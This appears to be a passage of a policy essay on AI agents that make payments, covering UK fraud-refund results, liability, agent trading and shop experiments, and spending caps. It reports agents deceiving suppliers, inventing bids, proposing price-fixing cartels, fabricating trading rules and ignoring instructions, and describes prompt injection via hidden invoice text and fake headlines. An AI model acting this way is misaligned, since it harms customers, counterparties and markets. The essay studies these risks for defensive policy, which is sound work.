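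Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, since part of a bad year is bad luck. But relative to their payments, the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best ones, a gap far too large for luck to explain. Several firms also said in interviews that they acted because of the scheme. One firm's chief executive reviewed its fraud controls because it faced paying refunds, and its losses were about half of what it had forecast.

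Losses were already falling before any firm had to pay under the scheme, which is the main reason for doubt. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* gives losses of £145 million for the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. That fall is nearly as large as the 21% that Frontier Economics found, though the two figures come from different data. Firms had known the final rules since December 2023, so they may have been preparing. Losses might also have kept falling without the scheme.

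Two other measures began in the same month. The regulator extended Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account, to about 99% of Faster Payments transactions. The largest banks had used it since 2020, so the extension probably had a modest effect. On 30 October, a new law gave banks more time to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent. The scheme also gave banks a reason to hold payments, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any increase in delays.

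Fraud might also have grown without the scheme, because AI was making scams more convincing. If so, the true effect is larger than £73 million. The scheme very likely reduced fraud, especially at firms that had been receiving a lot of it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Where the fraud may have gone

The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad, and Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses on such payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused the whole increase, its net benefit would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for scams that victims have not yet reported.

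The scheme probably didn't cause the whole increase in losses abroad. More than half of the growth in UK Finance's figures had happened by the end of 2024, when the scheme was less than three months old. Losses through crypto exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising steadily since early 2023. Most of these crypto losses are already in the data that Frontier Economics used, so a shift to crypto can't explain the fall it found.

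Even on the worst assumption, the extra losses abroad offset only about half of the fall in losses at home. Agents might make this kind of shift easier. A fraudster who wants a person to pay through a crypto exchange has to talk them through opening an account, which gives the person time to become suspicious. An agent that already has access to both a bank account and a crypto wallet could switch between them in seconds.

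### Whether customers became careless

Frontier Economics found no evidence that people take less care when they expect their money back, which is what critics of compulsory refunds fear. Firms also rejected only about 0.5% of claims by value as fraud by the customer, although some firms suspected more fraud than they could prove.

The refusal rate is a weaker test of carelessness than it looks, because a low rate may only mean that the standard is hard to apply. One bank said it had refused no claims for carelessness because the bar for gross negligence was so high. Also, in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed, so it could not have made the rest less careful.

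Customers who use agents would be more likely to know about a refund promise, because they could read the terms when they set the agent up. They would also choose their limits without a fraudster hurrying them. A business that expects a refund might let its agent pay invoices of up to £10,000 instead of £1,000. The UK results neither confirm nor rule out this kind of carelessness.

### Who bears the largest losses

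In the first year, 108 reimbursable claims, 0.07% of the total, exceeded the £85,000 cap, according to Frontier Economics. They averaged about £161,000, roughly 150 times the average claim.

| Part of the 108 claims | Amount |
|---|---|
| Below the cap, which firms had to repay | £9.2 million |
| Above the cap, which firms repaid voluntarily | £2.9 million |
| Above the cap, which customers lost | £5.3 million |

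The money above the cap was 4.7% of all reimbursable losses, about half what the regulator had expected. If the regulator had kept its original cap of £415,000, firms would have had to repay another £4.9 million, far less than the £30 million a year it had estimated. These figures will probably rise as victims report investment scams, which tend to be larger.

The £5.3 million gap is small for the scheme as a whole, but the average loss for the people affected was about £49,000. Some banks repaid nearly everything above the cap, and others repaid none of it.

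Firms' earlier worries about the cost had some basis. At one firm, the annual cost of refunds rose by 2.6% of revenue even with the cap in place.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the UK security think tank RUSI, gives an example of fraud by prompt injection. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster, and the owner never sees the payment.

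The owner could first claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. But a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner consented to paying every invoice below £1,000 when setting up the agent.

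The owner can reply that they agreed to pay their suppliers, not a stranger whose account number appeared in hidden text. How well this argument works probably depends on which payments the owner allowed the agent to make. If they allowed it to pay only five suppliers at account numbers they had checked, the payment was clearly outside what they agreed to. If they told it to pay whatever invoices came in, the bank has a much better case.

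If the bank successfully argues that the owner's consent made the payment authorised, the owner can turn to the fraud scheme, which covers authorised payments and includes businesses of this size. But the scheme's rules define a scam as using dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money. The bank can argue that the fraudster deceived only a piece of software, because the owner didn't know about the payment, which would leave the owner with nothing under either rule.

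The owner can reasonably reply that if a human bookkeeper had read and paid a fake invoice without the owner's knowledge, the bank would probably accept that the fraudster had deceived the business. Businesses and charities always act through somebody else. The rest of the definition also fits, because the money went to someone the business did not intend to pay. This seems the better reading, but as RUSI points out, the rules do not settle the question.

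*UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The regulator warned in November that agents can make it unclear which protections consumers receive, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

### Fraud leaves a trail, but an honest error does not

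Suppose an invoice contains no hidden text, but the agent misreads £95.00 as £950.00. It pays a real supplier at the right account, and the amount is below the limit, so neither bank has reason to be suspicious.

Fraud is easier to spot than agents' mistakes because the money has to end up with the fraudster. If the same hidden text fooled the agents of 500 businesses, one account might receive 500 payments from strangers in a week, and its bank could freeze it. Many UK firms responded to the scheme by looking for accounts like this. If 500 agents instead misread invoices, the money would go to 500 honest suppliers. Making the suppliers' banks pay half of the refunds would achieve nothing, because they couldn't have prevented the errors.

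PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the business's own bank may not see what the customer authorised. The bank would then need a record, such as a signed mandate, to recognise the error. The agent's developer is better placed to prevent misread invoices, but the UK scheme puts no cost on developers.

Money lost to an honest error is often easier to recover than money lost to fraud. A supplier who receives £855 too much will usually return it to keep the customer. Fraudsters move the money on, and firms that sent scam payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. But an investor whose agent bought the wrong shares has no claim on the seller, who did nothing wrong.

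The UK results are therefore fairly good evidence for making firms repay when someone tricks an agent, but poor evidence that repayment would reduce an agent's own mistakes.

### Whether repayment leads firms to set limits

If firms that have to repay set sensible limits on their own, regulators have less need to require them. The UK evidence is mixed. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had capped the value of payments abroad and to crypto firms, after resisting such blunt restrictions for some time. Others moved away from simple thresholds and now use software to pick out payments that look risky. That makes sense for fraud, since a £200 payment to a known fraudster is worse than a £5,000 payment to a builder. But the software offers less protection against an agent's error, because the mistaken payment may look normal.

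Banks also delay and block more payments than before. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever, and others described extra warnings and questions. Firms did not provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine, so the size of the increase is unknown. The number of Faster Payments still grew by 12% in the scheme's first year, which suggests the extra checks haven't driven customers away.

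Changing the cap would be a useful test. The regulator set it at £85,000 to match the limit on deposit protection at the time, which has since risen to £120,000. If the regulator raised the fraud cap to the same level, banks would owe more on payments above £85,000, and they might start to check those payments more carefully. There are too few large losses for a count of them to be very informative. Even if the change prevented a fifth of the 108 largest claims, a fall of about 22 in one year could easily be chance. Banks hold far more payments than that, so a count of held payments would be more useful if every bank counted them the same way.

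For agents, the regulator could make some firms repay customers for agents' errors a year before others. It would then record each firm's default spending limits, how many customers raised them, how many genuine payments the limits blocked, and the largest loss on any account. If the first group tightened its limits and the second did not, the repayment rule would be the likely reason. The first group might also stop accepting agents, in which case the rule would have had the effect of a ban.

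## How do agents behave when they are given money?

Limits on agents are worthwhile only if agents make expensive mistakes often enough to matter, or if many agents make them at once. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether they do by giving agents shops to run and money to trade, and by trying to fool them.

### Running a shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. After these changes, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money.

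The agent was still easy to manipulate. When an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, the agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose, the shop would pay the difference with no cap, much like the written options described earlier. At $1.65 a pound, it would have owed $400. The plan went ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

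The shop also had a manager, a second agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing many blind spots, which makes a copy of an agent a poor check on it. A person was a better check, since Anthropic never gave the agent a way to pay suppliers, and it got its better results while it had to ask someone before each purchase.

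Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also built a simulated version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this test, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The agent starts with $500, according to TechFeed, and its score is the average final balance over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

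These averages don't show how bad the worst run was. Four runs that each ended with about $13,980 and one that ended with nothing would also average $11,182. A run that bad is a real possibility, because long tasks sometimes go badly wrong. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) cites the original 2025 version of the test as evidence that every model has runs in which it derails or gives up.

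### Trading with real and virtual money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which 3,505 agents traded with customers' own money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens whose value depends mostly on publicity. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, but each agent's owner chose its settings and strategy.

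The median agent ended with about half its money, and only 16.2% made a profit. Yet the owners together withdrew 92% of the crypto they had put in, presumably because some agents, or some large accounts, did much better than the rest. The tournament charged 2.3% on each trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token, so these losses are a poor guide to how an agent would perform with a portfolio of ordinary shares.

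The same researchers ran a second fleet of 500 to 599 agents from June to August 2026. The agents traded contracts that track crypto prices, mostly with virtual money but at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange made money on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents came out ahead, compared with 53% of the traders.

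Bencsik and colleagues tested newer models, with 16 agents on each. The agents built forecasting programs from disguised market data, then staked a virtual $10 on the forecasts over four rounds. The average gain was 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None beat the platform's own program, which gained 28.2%.

Runs also differed widely. In four of the five experiments, Opus agents with the same instructions ended more than 10 percentage points apart. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything. So a customer who tries an agent once and likes the result has learned very little about what it will do next time.

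Some earlier results were more favourable. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding over four months, and had smaller losses along the way. But in *When Agents Trade* (2025), one agent design's returns on Tesla shares ranged from −38.72% to +21.91%, depending on the model it used.

### Losses within the customer's instructions

Some of the agents in these tests broke their instructions. In the second fleet, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Before the memecoin tournament, agents often made up rules about when to sell. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the software around the model cut the rate of invented rules from 57% to 3% in testing. Fabrications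 still appeared in 13.3% of trades made with real money, but that rate fell to 6.1% over three weeks.

But many of the worst losses came from trades that broke no instruction. Agents in the second fleet could borrow to trade, and the median agent took positions worth five times the money behind them. With $1,000 behind a $5,000 position, a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction loses the whole $1,000. A sensible trader would borrow less when prices are volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions by how much prices had been moving, and found that the median position was five times the money behind it in every group.

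Prices typically moved about 0.31% an hour in the calmest sixth of positions and 1.75% in the most volatile sixth. If hourly moves are independent, the typical daily moves are about 1.5% and 8.6%, so a 20% move in a day is extremely unlikely in the first group and quite possible in the second.

The system had to close 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%) because the money behind them had run out. These positions accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Most of them came from agents that followed price trends and whose owners had set them to trade as often as possible, and a perfectly obedient agent would have done the same.

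*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a test called PortBench, in which models that followed every rule still had large losses under stress.

| What goes wrong | Would obedience prevent it? | Would a small dedicated account limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trades on a deleted strategy | Yes | Yes |
| The agent takes the same risk in a wild market as in a calm one | No | Yes, if the customer can't owe more than the balance |
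| The agent believes a false headline and sells | No | Yes |
| The agent fixes prices with a competitor | Only if the owner forbade it | No, because a fine could exceed the balance |

Asking the agents to think about the danger did not help. Agents that wrote down how far the price could move before they lost everything still chose positions of the same size. They lost everything in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not write it down, probably because the agents that wrote it down were already taking more risk.

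Barton and colleagues calculated that a mechanical rule would have worked better. Closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39%, mostly by preventing the disastrous losses, though the fleet would still have lost money. In practice, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit during one 48-hour period, much as Knight Capital had a limit that was not connected to its router.

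### Buying and negotiating

There is less evidence about agents that shop for people. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that different models, choosing from the same products, gave them very different market shares. A customer's choice of model can therefore decide which brand they get. This kind of error is hard to notice because the customer still gets a working product within the price limit.

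Negotiation is riskier, because the other side may also use an agent. Andon Labs runs a competitive version of its vending test in which agents on different models can email and trade. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In five runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

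A spending limit does little to protect a buyer when sellers' agents collude. Suppose a customer lets an agent pay up to $200 for a coffee machine that normally costs $150, and the main sellers' agents have agreed to charge $190. The customer pays $40 too much, and the limit doesn't block the purchase. The sellers' owners could also be liable for a cartel they never asked their agents to form.

Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 often mentioned being in a simulation, so it might behave better with real customers. But in one run, the model called price fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later proposed it anyway.

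### Attempts to mislead the agent

Ren and colleagues tested whether an agent can be talked into a financial action it has no authority to take. They compared three designs using 36 attacks and 8 legitimate requests.

| Design | Attacks accepted, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Agent with no safeguards | 36 |
| Agent with rules in its prompt | 20 |
| Agent that can only propose actions, which ordinary code checks | 0 |

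The third design also let through all eight legitimate requests. By the earlier 3/n rule, a perfect score on 36 attacks shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 8%. The better reason to trust this design is that the code doesn't read the attacker's message, so persuasive wording can't affect the code's output.

A second agent is much weaker protection than code. In another test that Ren and colleagues cover, attackers who compromised the agent in charge of risk changed its decision on at least 95.5% of the days when an attack was possible.

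An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent with a false headline, without giving it any instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three models 300 shares and an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They nearly always sold the whole position. A filter that looks for hidden commands would probably miss this attack, because the headline contains only a false statement.

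The models also received copies of real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release reduced the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they received a copy of it. Luna did much better on two false reports of explosions, holding its shares in 318 of 324 cases and usually writing that the news needed confirmation.

Testing a model on old hoaxes may overstate how well it would resist new ones. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when a fake report from 2013 named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. It sold in 96% when the researchers replaced the name with "the President". The model had apparently remembered the event instead of judging the claim.

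Even an attack that works on 1% of agents could be profitable, because the attacker can try it on a million at once.

### When agents make the same mistake

The memecoin tournament produced the clearest case so far of agents crowding into one trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. These agents had different owners and instructions but shared a model and a source of market data. Their portfolios also became more alike during the tournament. However, 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers, so the agents did not all trade in the same direction.

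Bencsik and colleagues measured the similarity more precisely. In one experiment, the daily results of eight Opus 5.5 agents had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For eight agents this gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.81), or about 1.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/0.81, which is still about 1.2. The correlation for Kimi K3 agents was about 0.5, which gives a maximum of about two. All of these agents had the same instructions, so the agents of ordinary customers would probably be less alike.

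Correlation between losses matters a great deal to a firm that has promised refunds. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $5,000. It should expect to refund about $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $50,000, so even a bad year costs little more than $600,000. If the losses have a correlation of 0.81, the standard deviation is about $4.5 million. The developer in the earlier example, with $2 million in assets, could easily survive a bad year if losses were independent, but not if they were this correlated.

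Some evidence, however, suggests that language models are less likely than financial professionals to copy other traders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic test of herding with language models in place of the professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans.

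But agents can act alike without copying each other. If 1,000 agents running on the same model read the same headline, they may all independently decide to sell. The low rate of copying suggests that panics are less likely to spread from trader to trader, but it offers little protection against an error that every agent makes on its own.

Using a mix of models helps less than one might hope. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly they behaved after allowing for their response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

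Agents that act alike can be useful. Ross and colleagues found that adding more agents to simulated markets with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value. But when every agent read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with no agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in that test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than chance.

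In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) calculates that if investment agents were equally concentrated, their combined opinions would be worth those of about two independent investors, however many customers they had. At that concentration, an attacker who compromised a single provider would do about 5.7 times as much damage as in a market with many providers.

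In Kohli's simulation, market-wide sell-offs came from automatic rules that made many agents cut their risk at the same moment. Concentration among a few providers did not make these sell-offs worse, because agents with the same opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Varying the rules between customers, spreading trades over several days and pausing agents in a crisis reduced the worst agent-driven falls by 63%, while using more providers had no effect.

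### Limits that make a crash worse

Wang and Saxena also tested what limits do when many agents trade the same stock. They simulated a thinly traded stock with 400 agents, each holding 300 shares. The table shows the average largest price fall for agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| Controls | After a fake headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
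| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents must find a second source for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has a position limit and stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| All agents stop for ten minutes after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 9.2% |

US exchanges did not pause trading in large stocks after the fake headline, because their rule compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling. This is a good argument for pauses at the broker, which can see the agents' orders.

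The loss limit in this simulation stopped the agent without selling the shares. When Wang and Saxena instead used a stop-loss, which sells the shares automatically after a 3% fall, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed the price down and triggered the next customer's stop-loss.

This seems to conflict with the finding that automatic exits improved results in the crypto fleet, but the difference is probably one of scale. A few hundred agents with mostly virtual money could not move the price, so each could sell at a small loss. If most of a small company's shareholders had the same rule, they could not all sell at a small loss. A limit that is good for one customer can therefore be dangerous when everyone has it. Stopping the agent without selling is safer for the market, but the customer still holds the shares and has to decide what to do with them.

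### Whether better models remove the need for limits

These errors may fade as models improve. The office shop went from regular losses to regular profits in about six months, and the best score in the vending simulation roughly doubled between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 5. All 16 Opus 5.5 agents took part in the staking experiment, but only half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. Newer models may also be more consistent. When Barton and colleagues gave models the same trading decision several times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with about 90% to 95% for two Qwen models. If errors become rare enough, a limit would mostly block payments that the customer wanted.

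Newer models have not consistently earned more or behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Fable 5, released soon afterwards, earned less than Opus 4.7 and went back to deceiving suppliers. Opus 5 then set the earnings record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Higher profits are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safer, since some profits come from treating other people badly.

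Better models have also made little measurable difference to trading. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models and could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions. The changes that clearly helped were to the software around the model. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had also found that high scores on standard tests did not translate into trading skill.

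Even if errors become rarer, people are likely to trust a better agent with more money. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 payments and has a limit of $500. A new model makes serious errors in only 1 of every 100,000, so the customer raises the limit to $20,000. Although the new agent errs a tenth as often, the largest possible loss is 40 times as big, and the maximum expected loss per payment rises from 5 cents to 20 cents.

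Companies are already giving agents more authority. Robinhood's agents started with shares and soon gained options and crypto. Andon Labs went from an office vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This may be sensible, since a more reliable agent can do more useful work. But the customer should choose the new limit based on how much they could afford to lose, which a lower error rate doesn't change.

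Proving that a model no longer needs limits would also take a very long record. To show with 95% confidence that it makes a disastrous error in fewer than one in a million actions, a firm would need about three million actions without one. Robinhood's customers could supply that many in a few hours. But the calculation assumes that the actions are independent, and they aren't if agents that share a model take them all on the same quiet day. The firm would learn almost nothing from them about how those agents would react to a convincing false headline. It would also have to start again with each new model, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both did worse than an earlier model. It might not know when to start again, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, providers can update a model without the firm changing anything.

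## Who should set the limits, and how tight

The customer, the firm, a payment scheme or a regulator could set an AI agent's spending limit. The customer knows what they can afford to lose, and the firm knows more about how often agents fail. A payment scheme or a regulator can protect people who never think about limits. The UK and India both already let someone other than the account holder start payments within a cap. In the UK the customer chooses the cap, while India sets ceilings centrally.

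### The UK lets the customer choose

A variable recurring payment (VRP) lets a company take repeated payments of different sizes from a customer's bank account without asking for approval each time. According to Stripe's *Variable recurring payments and UK open banking*, the customer agrees in advance to a maximum amount, a frequency, a time window and the account that receives the money. The bank checks each payment against those terms, so the company can't exceed them. The customer can withdraw consent at any time.

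Suppose a customer lets an agent pay one grocer up to £80 at a time and £300 a month. If a fault makes the agent order £80 of groceries every day, the bank blocks the fourth order because it would take the month's total to £320.

People in the UK made 351 million open banking payments in 2025, according to *cVRP* (Leung, Bos and Corbett, 2026). Open banking lets outside companies start payments from a bank account with the customer's consent. About 16% of the payments, or roughly 56 million, were variable recurring payments (VRPs), nearly twice as many as the year before. But most of that growth came from people moving money between their own accounts, where a mistake is easy to reverse. These transfers are therefore weak evidence about how well caps work when an agent pays strangers.

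Regulation Tomorrow's *Open banking update* (2025) reports that 31 firms joined together to extend variable recurring payments (VRPs) to payments to businesses. Mondaq's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* lists possible uses including loan repayments, insurance premiums and subscriptions. Stripe thinks these commercial payments will probably need settled rules on who is liable for errors, because a cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't determine who bears it.

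The customer may also have less influence over the limits than it seems. The official rules in Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* let the payment company fill in the limits, as long as the customer can change them.

### India sets ceilings centrally

India's main instant payment system is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). In August 2024 its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, launched UPI Circle, which lets an account holder share the account with up to five other people. The account holder can approve each payment or let the other person pay without approval. At launch, the operator capped payments made without approval at ₹5,000 each (under $60) and ₹15,000 a month (under $180) for each person. The account holder can choose a lower monthly limit but not a higher one.

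The operator designed UPI Circle for relatives and household staff, but an AI agent that pays on its own creates much the same risk. The monthly ceiling of ₹15,000 applies to each delegate, so five delegates could together spend ₹75,000 a month.

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sets a different kind of ceiling for automatic payments such as subscriptions, one that a payment can exceed only if the customer authenticates it. A company can normally collect up to ₹15,000 at a time without the customer authenticating again. Since December 2023 the limit has been ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The customer gets at least 24 hours' notice and can cancel.

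| | UK VRPs | UPI Circle, without approval | India's automatic payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the highest figure | The customer, sometimes starting from the company's suggestion | The payment scheme | The central bank |
| Limit per payment | Whatever the customer agreed | ₹5,000 | ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for three types of payment |
| Limit per month | Whatever the customer agreed | ₹15,000 per delegate | None set centrally |
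| Above the limit | The customer has to give a new consent | The account holder has to approve or pay | The customer has to authenticate the payment |

India is already connecting UPI to AI assistants at scale, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned. Neither India nor the UK appears to publish figures on how many mistaken payments its caps block, or how many of the payments that get through are disputed. These figures would help show whether the caps are at the right level.

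### What a tight cap costs

A cap that is too tight blocks payments the customer wants, and one that is too loose permits the loss it was meant to stop. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a month that the customer wants:

- 80 are for £50 or less.
- 12 are between £50 and £200.
- Five are between £200 and £500.
- Two are between £500 and £1,000.
- One is between £1,000 and £2,000.

The customer has to approve each payment above the cap, which takes 50p worth of their time. Once in every 500 months, on average, a fault makes the agent send ten unwanted payments at exactly the cap before anyone stops it. If c is the cap in pounds and N(c) is the number of wanted payments above it, the average monthly cost in pounds is

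0.5 × N(c) + (1/500) × 10c

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an agent that is five times as reliable, with one fault in 2,500 months.

| Cap per payment | Payments to approve each month | Loss if the fault occurs | Average monthly cost | The same, for a more reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 20 | £500 | £11.00 | £10.20 |
| £200 | 8 | £2,000 | £8.00 | £4.80 |
| £500 | 3 | £5,000 | £11.50 | £3.50 |
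| £1,000 | 1 | £10,000 | £20.50 | £4.50 |
| £2,000 | 0 | £20,000 | £40.00 | £8.00 |

The best cap is £200 for the first agent and £500 for the more reliable one. A £2,000 cap never interferes with what the customer wants to do, but with the first agent it costs far more on average than any other cap. Merrill Lynch's limits were similarly loose and rarely stopped a mistaken order.

For the first agent, a cap that is too loose is also much worse than one that is too tight. Cutting its cap from £200 to £50 adds £3 a month to the average cost, while raising it to £2,000 adds £32. This result depends on the invented numbers. With the more reliable agent, a £50 cap costs slightly more than a £2,000 one. If each approval cost the customer £5 because the agent was booking scarce tickets, the best cap would be higher.

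The worst possible loss matters as well as the average cost. A customer with £5,000 in savings might prefer the £200 cap even with the more reliable agent, because a fault at £500 would take everything. So what the customer can afford to lose should set an upper bound on the cap, and the agent's reliability should matter only below that bound. The customer knows how much they can afford to lose and the firm is more likely to know how reliable the agent is, which is a good reason for both to have a say.

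A single legal ceiling can't take account of differences between people. A limit that suits someone with £800 in the bank would be a nuisance to someone with £80,000. A uniform safety standard has the same weakness in Shavell's model.

### Most people keep the number they are given

Whoever sets the default limit has a lot of influence over the limit people end up with. The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically, with a default contribution of 3% of pay. About three-quarters of the participants who joined this way were contributing 3%, compared with about one in eight of those who had chosen to join shortly before.

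If customers treat spending caps the same way, changing the suggested cap on a settings page could matter more than most regulations. Suppose a company with a million customers suggests a monthly cap of £1,000 instead of £200, and three-quarters of them accept it. Their agents could then spend an extra £600 million a month. A company that earns a fee on each payment has a reason to suggest the higher figure.

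Unlike a pension contribution, a spending cap that is too tight blocks a payment, which prompts the customer to change it. Customers will tend not to correct a cap that is too loose, because nothing prompts them to until the money has gone. It is therefore safer to start with a tight default.

Customers may also loosen their limits as they gain experience. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users did. Some of this is healthy, but a customer annoyed at a blocked payment might raise the cap tenfold and forget about it. A delay before increases take effect would help. British gambling sites have to let customers lower their deposit limits immediately but make them wait 24 hours to raise them. An agent's payment cap could work the same way, with a separate option to approve one urgent payment, such as a flight, without raising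 the cap.

The people who delegate most readily may also be the worst at choosing limits. The Mills Review surveyed 5,026 UK adults and found the following:

| What the AI does | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
| Reviews accounts and makes recommendations | 36% |
| Takes actions but asks permission each time | 30% |
| Acts alone within goals set in advance | 20% |

The survey classed 26% of adults as uncritical of AI, including 7% who also lacked confidence in using it. The Review describes uncritical users as more open to autonomous financial products but perhaps less aware of the risks. Only about two in five people correctly identified how much protection they have when they use general AI tools for financial advice. Most people have never tried the products they were asked about, so their answers are a rough guide at best. But the answers suggest that the default should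 protect someone who accepts it without reading it.

### UK regulators want limits but have not chosen a number

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents in finance. These would include mandates that have a defined scope and limits, and that firms can verify and customers can revoke. The UK has no standard way for a customer to delegate authority to an agent across financial products, and no register of the companies that operate agents.

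The Review does not specify how large the limits should be. It favors developing standards through open finance, a planned extension of open banking to products such as savings, pensions and insurance, but acknowledges that agents may spread faster than open finance matures. That seems a serious drawback, because Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million payments started by agents in one week in February 2026.

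The Review also explains how unclear liability can produce a limit nobody chose. If a firm can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake, it will probably ask the customer to confirm every payment. The agent's limit for acting alone is then zero, whatever the customer wanted. Settling who pays could do more to make agents useful than debating whether to cap payments at £200 or £500.

Within three to six months of the Mills Review's report, the FCA plans to review which AI services fall under its rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Its two main accountability regimes will not change. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and the other regime makes senior managers personally responsible for their part of the business.

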